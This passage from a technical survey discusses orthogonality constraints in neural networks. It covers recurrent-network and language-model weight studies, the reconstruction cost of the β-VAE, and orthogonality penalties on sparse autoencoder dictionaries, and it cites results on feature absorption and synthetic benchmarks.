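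Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017), in *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, varied the strictness within one design. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step of a sequence, so stretching and shrinking compound quickly. They wrote the matrix as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, and kept every stretch factor within a chosen margin of 1. A margin of 0 forces exact orthogonality. One task was to recognise handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, and another was to predict the next character of a sentence:

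| Margin | Digits (accuracy) | Short sentences (bits per character) | All lengths (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.01 | 85.5% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 93.8% | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| No limit | 93.2% | 2.06 | 2.34 |

Exact orthogonality did badly on digits and on short sentences, but it helped once the data included long sentences. On an artificial task that required remembering symbols for 10,000 steps, the network without a limit never learned.

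All the networks in the table started with an orthogonal matrix. Accuracy on the digits was only 66.7% with no limit and a conventional random start, so starting orthogonal helped much more than staying orthogonal.

Vorontsov and colleagues also found a likely reason for the harm on the digits. The network's activation function, tanh, shrinks signals slightly at each step, and the freer matrices offset this with stretch factors averaging about 1.05. When the researchers multiplied the signal by 1.05 in the strictly orthogonal network, it nearly matched the best result. Since that multiplication preserves every right angle, most of the harm on the digits seems to have come from keeping the signal's length fixed.

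Whether the constraint is soft or hard may therefore matter less than how far it lets the weights depart from orthogonality. In *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a hard limit that kept stretch factors in a band around 1 beat the ordinary soft penalty in a 68-layer image classifier, over five runs each.

### Right angles or just equal lengths?

None of these comparisons separates the effect of right angles from that of controlling the lengths of weight vectors. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, separated the two effects in language models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters. Each row of their weight matrices holds one neuron's input weights. They divided the rows into blocks and required right angles only between rows in the same block. With a block size of 1, there are no right angles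 to enforce, and training only handles each row's direction and length separately. Training treats lengths the same way with larger blocks, so any further change in the loss comes from the right angles.

Controlling the lengths helped. In the smallest model it reduced the loss by 0.013 to 0.018 nats compared with Muon, an optimizer that makes each *update* to a matrix roughly orthogonal but leaves the matrix itself free. Adding right angles did not help:

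- Blocks of 8 rows raised the loss by about 0.001, too little to distinguish from no effect.
- Blocks of 32 raised it by 0.0052 in the smallest model, 0.0019 in the middle one and 0.0008 in the largest.
- Bigger blocks did worse still.

Making rows orthogonal in blocks of 32 constrains only about 3% of the pairs of rows in a matrix with 1,024 rows. Without the constraint, the rows within each block were already nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.025 for random directions. Forcing these cosines to zero made the matrices better conditioned, which is desirable under the theory of stable signals, but it also raised the loss.

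Requiring orthogonal weights raises the loss partly because an orthogonal square matrix has only about half as many adjustable numbers as an unconstrained one. When Hu and colleagues let a further learned matrix mix the rows within each block of 32, nearly all of the extra loss disappeared, but the weights the network actually used were no longer orthogonal.

Hu and colleagues then re-examined five methods whose reported gains had been credited to orthogonality. One of them, StelLA, fine-tunes a language model through small added matrices. Fixing the lengths of the vectors in those matrices raised accuracy by 2.12 points, and also requiring the vectors to be at right angles lowered it by 0.09 points. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) had found that orthogonal weights suit attention layers, while a constraint that leaves vector lengths free suits the neurons' layers, but it tested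 only GPT-2 small in a few training runs. In Hu and colleagues' larger models, neither constraint beat length control in the layers where that paper recommended it. This was not an exact replication, because they used blocks and a different training recipe.

Hu and colleagues did not test soft penalties and ran their main experiments on language models, so their results do not overturn the gains Bansal and colleagues found in image classifiers. But those gains, too, might have come from controlling lengths.

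Any harm from these constraints is to the network itself, but we can learn little about superposition from it because these constraints can leave overlaps in place. As the first section explained, a square orthogonal matrix preserves existing overlaps, and a matrix with more columns than rows can have orthogonal rows but overlapping columns. A transformer's neurons usually write to the residual stream through a matrix of this second shape, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors.

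### The β-VAE and its price

Disentanglement research constrains the latents of a generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input x as a probability distribution over a short list of latents z, draws a sample from it and decodes the sample back into an image. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained such models to maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

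The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed distribution p, in which the latents are independent and normally distributed. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Higgins and colleagues used larger values so that each latent would control one factor of the image, such as position or size.

We can calculate the price exactly in a linear model. Suppose the data are a sum of independent, normally distributed factors along perpendicular directions, factor i has variance vᵢ, and the decoder assumes noise of variance s². With enough latents, the best possible model reconstructs factor i with a squared error of

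the smaller of vᵢ and βs².

For factors with variances 4, 1 and 0.2 and s² = 0.1, an ordinary VAE has an error of 0.1 on each, or 0.3 in total. At β = 4, the first two errors rise to 0.4. The model drops the third factor because encoding it would no longer lower the loss, so its error rises to its full variance of 0.2, and the total error is 1.0. Increasing β thus increases the error on every factor and removes the weakest ones, much as the L1 penalty did in the toy models.

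The benefit of this is less certain. Two independent factors a and b, each normally distributed with variance 1, can be rotated by 45°, as in the first section, to give the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. These are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A decoder that undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images from the mixtures as from the original factors, so a model cannot learn which pair is the right one from unlabelled images alone, however many there are.

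Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about the model or the data. To test whether a network's architecture and training might still favour the right axes in practice, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings, including the strength of the penalty, affected the separation scores more than the choice of method did. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated models without labels.

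They also found no clear evidence that better-separated latents let a classifier trained on them learn from fewer examples. The tasks they tested were simple, such as predicting the factors themselves. Van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, did find faster learning on visual puzzles that require working out a rule relating several images. So the benefit probably depends on whether the task needs the factors one at a time.

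These datasets also made separation easier. Each has a handful of factors that vary independently, and the models had ten latents, enough for every factor. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Träuble, Creager and colleagues made some factors correlated, and the models learned latents that mixed them. A small number of labels could correct this. The mixing occurred because the β-VAE objective favours independent latents, and the true factors were no longer independent.

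*Mechanistic Independence* (2025), whose definition of disentanglement the first section used, tries to avoid this assumption. It identifies factors by how each one changes the data, so the factors can be correlated. It still needs other assumptions about the data, so it does not contradict the impossibility proof, which rules out success only when there are no such assumptions.

The β-VAE penalty makes the network reconstruct its inputs less accurately. But we can learn little from the standard experiments about how much removing superposition harms a network, because the factors in their data would have fitted into separate latents anyway.

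### Orthogonal dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder does not change the network it is used to study, so a penalty on its dictionary can improve or damage only the description of that network. The dictionary usually has far more entries than the layer has dimensions. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) used 65,536 entries for a 2,304-dimensional layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

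Orthogonal dictionaries are meant to prevent two kinds of error. In feature absorption, a general entry such as "starts with E" fails to activate on particular words, such as "elephant", because the entry for that word already encodes the first letter. In feature composition, two independent features such as "red" and "square" merge into a single entry for "red square". A related problem is feature splitting, in which several narrow entries replace one broad one.

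Sparse autoencoders learn absorption because it lets them use fewer entries. Suppose "starts with E" and "elephant" have directions u and v, which are perpendicular unit vectors. "Elephant" activates both, so a dictionary with entries along u and v needs both entries to reconstruct u + v. If the second entry points along (u + v)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct u + v perfectly on its own. *A is for Absorption* (2024) confirmed this in an autoencoder trained on four features with orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

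In this example the true directions are orthogonal, but the faulty entry has a cosine of 0.71 with u. OrtSAE penalises such pairs. It adds

average over i of (largest cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over j ≠ i)²

to the loss, where the vᵢ are now the dictionary directions. To save computation, it compares each entry only with the others in a random group of 8,192. Even within one group, the penalty can't reach zero, since at most 4,608 directions fit into 2,304 dimensions without any positive overlap. Because the formula uses only the nearest neighbour, though, it mainly breaks up close pairs and tolerates the many small overlaps that a large dictionary can't avoid.

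These results are for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 70 active entries per token. BatchTopK is the same autoencoder without the penalty. A Matryoshka autoencoder nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activations by itself, which protects general entries.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Average cosine with nearest entry | Composition | Absorption |
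|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |

The penalty more than halved absorption and barely worsened reconstruction, and the same pattern appeared in a layer of Llama-3-8B. In one example, the penalty replaced an entry for "Queen" with two, one for the word and one for titles and royalty in general. Korznikov and colleagues did not report a rate for splitting. Researchers usually test for splitting by checking whether extra entries noticeably improve detection of a concept that one entry already detects.

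However, absorption depends on more than overlap. The Matryoshka autoencoder's directions were closer to their nearest neighbours than OrtSAE's, but it had much less absorption. It reduces the incentive to absorb general features, while OrtSAE penalises overlap, which is one symptom of absorption.

The composition score is weaker evidence, because it measures how well a second, smaller autoencoder can rebuild the dictionary's directions from shared parts. Directions that are far apart are hard to rebuild this way whether or not they mean anything. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that 9% of OrtSAE's entries are new has the same problem. They counted an entry as new if its cosine with every entry of the ordinary autoencoder was below 0.2. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically also count, because its cosine with the nearest of 65,536 others is usually only about 0.09. *Tree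 SAE* (2026) measures composition by the average cosine with the nearest entry, which an orthogonality penalty is designed to lower.

The same researchers (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that such scores can establish little. They trained the autoencoders mentioned in the seventh section, whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

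### Dictionaries when the true features are known

An orthogonality penalty helps when two dictionary entries overlap because of absorption, since the network itself doesn't have that overlap. But some networks store related concepts along overlapping directions, as the fourth section described, and there the dictionary should keep the overlap.

Suppose a network stores two features along directions with a cosine of 0.6. If we force their dictionary entries to be orthogonal, the best symmetric choice puts each entry about 18° from its feature's true direction. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, exact reconstruction requires coefficients of 0.95 on its own entry and 0.32 on the other, so the second feature wrongly appears to be weakly present. Using only the first entry avoids this error but loses 10% of the squared length. Either kind of overlap can produce a cosine of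 0.6 or 0.7, so the cosine doesn't show which kind the autoencoder is removing.

Researchers choose the features in synthetic data, so they can check whether an autoencoder finds them. In the simplest test by Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 independent and equally common features shared 100 dimensions, and the autoencoders had exactly 3,200 entries. BatchTopK, the method on which OrtSAE is based, explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the features. TopK, a stricter method that allows the same number of active entries on every input, found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43%, and the other three methods found 7–9%. The true directions in this test were random, and each typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, so a dictionary with much smaller overlaps could not match them.

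Correlations between features can also cause errors. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an autoencoder was trained on data with five known features. On average, 2 features were active, but the autoencoder could use only 1.8 active entries. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the entries for those four each absorbed a little of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they absorbed a little of the opposite direction, and without correlation there was no mixing. OrtSAE's penalty should discourage the mixing caused by positive correlation if the true directions are orthogonal. It would do little about the mixing caused by negative correlation, because an entry's negative cosines don't affect the penalty as long as some other cosine is larger.

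Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and most belong to hierarchies in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 entries because they assumed that real dictionaries also have fewer entries than there are features. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting the features, where 1 is perfect. Probes trained with labels reached 0.97. Stronger correlations improved the autoencoders' reconstruction, measured by variance explained, but slightly lowered their F1 scores.

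One autoencoder in this comparison relies on a form of orthogonality. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced it to separate the levels of a hierarchy while letting related features on the same level overlap. The autoencoder selects entries one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution, leaving a remainder orthogonal to that entry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, on their data, it explained more variance than any other type but recovered the true features poorly. With fewer dimensions, and therefore more overlap between the true features, it reconstructed the data even better but recovered the features even less well. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps to fit the data.

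That result does not apply directly to OrtSAE, which constrains the dictionary and selects its entries in the ordinary way, and neither synthetic study included it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared dot products of all pairs of entries instead of only the nearest. For a dictionary as large as OrtSAE's, with directions of length 1, the lowest possible total is only 3.5% below the total for random directions. Almost all the overlap that such a penalty can remove is therefore overlap above chance, including any that reflects related meanings. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead penalises the overlap between the direction that reads one general feature and the direction that writes another. Two related features can then keep overlapping directions and still be read separately, provided that there are no more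 such features than dimensions.

A fair test of OrtSAE would need data with both absorption and genuine overlap between related features. Existing benchmarks may have too little of either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's features are correlated, but their directions start random and are then pushed apart, so related features are no closer than unrelated ones. In the synthetic benchmark of *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), only 81 of about 18.6 million pairs of entries had a cosine of 0.70 or more. An orthogonality penalty would have had few close pairs to separate there, whether separating them helped or hurt.
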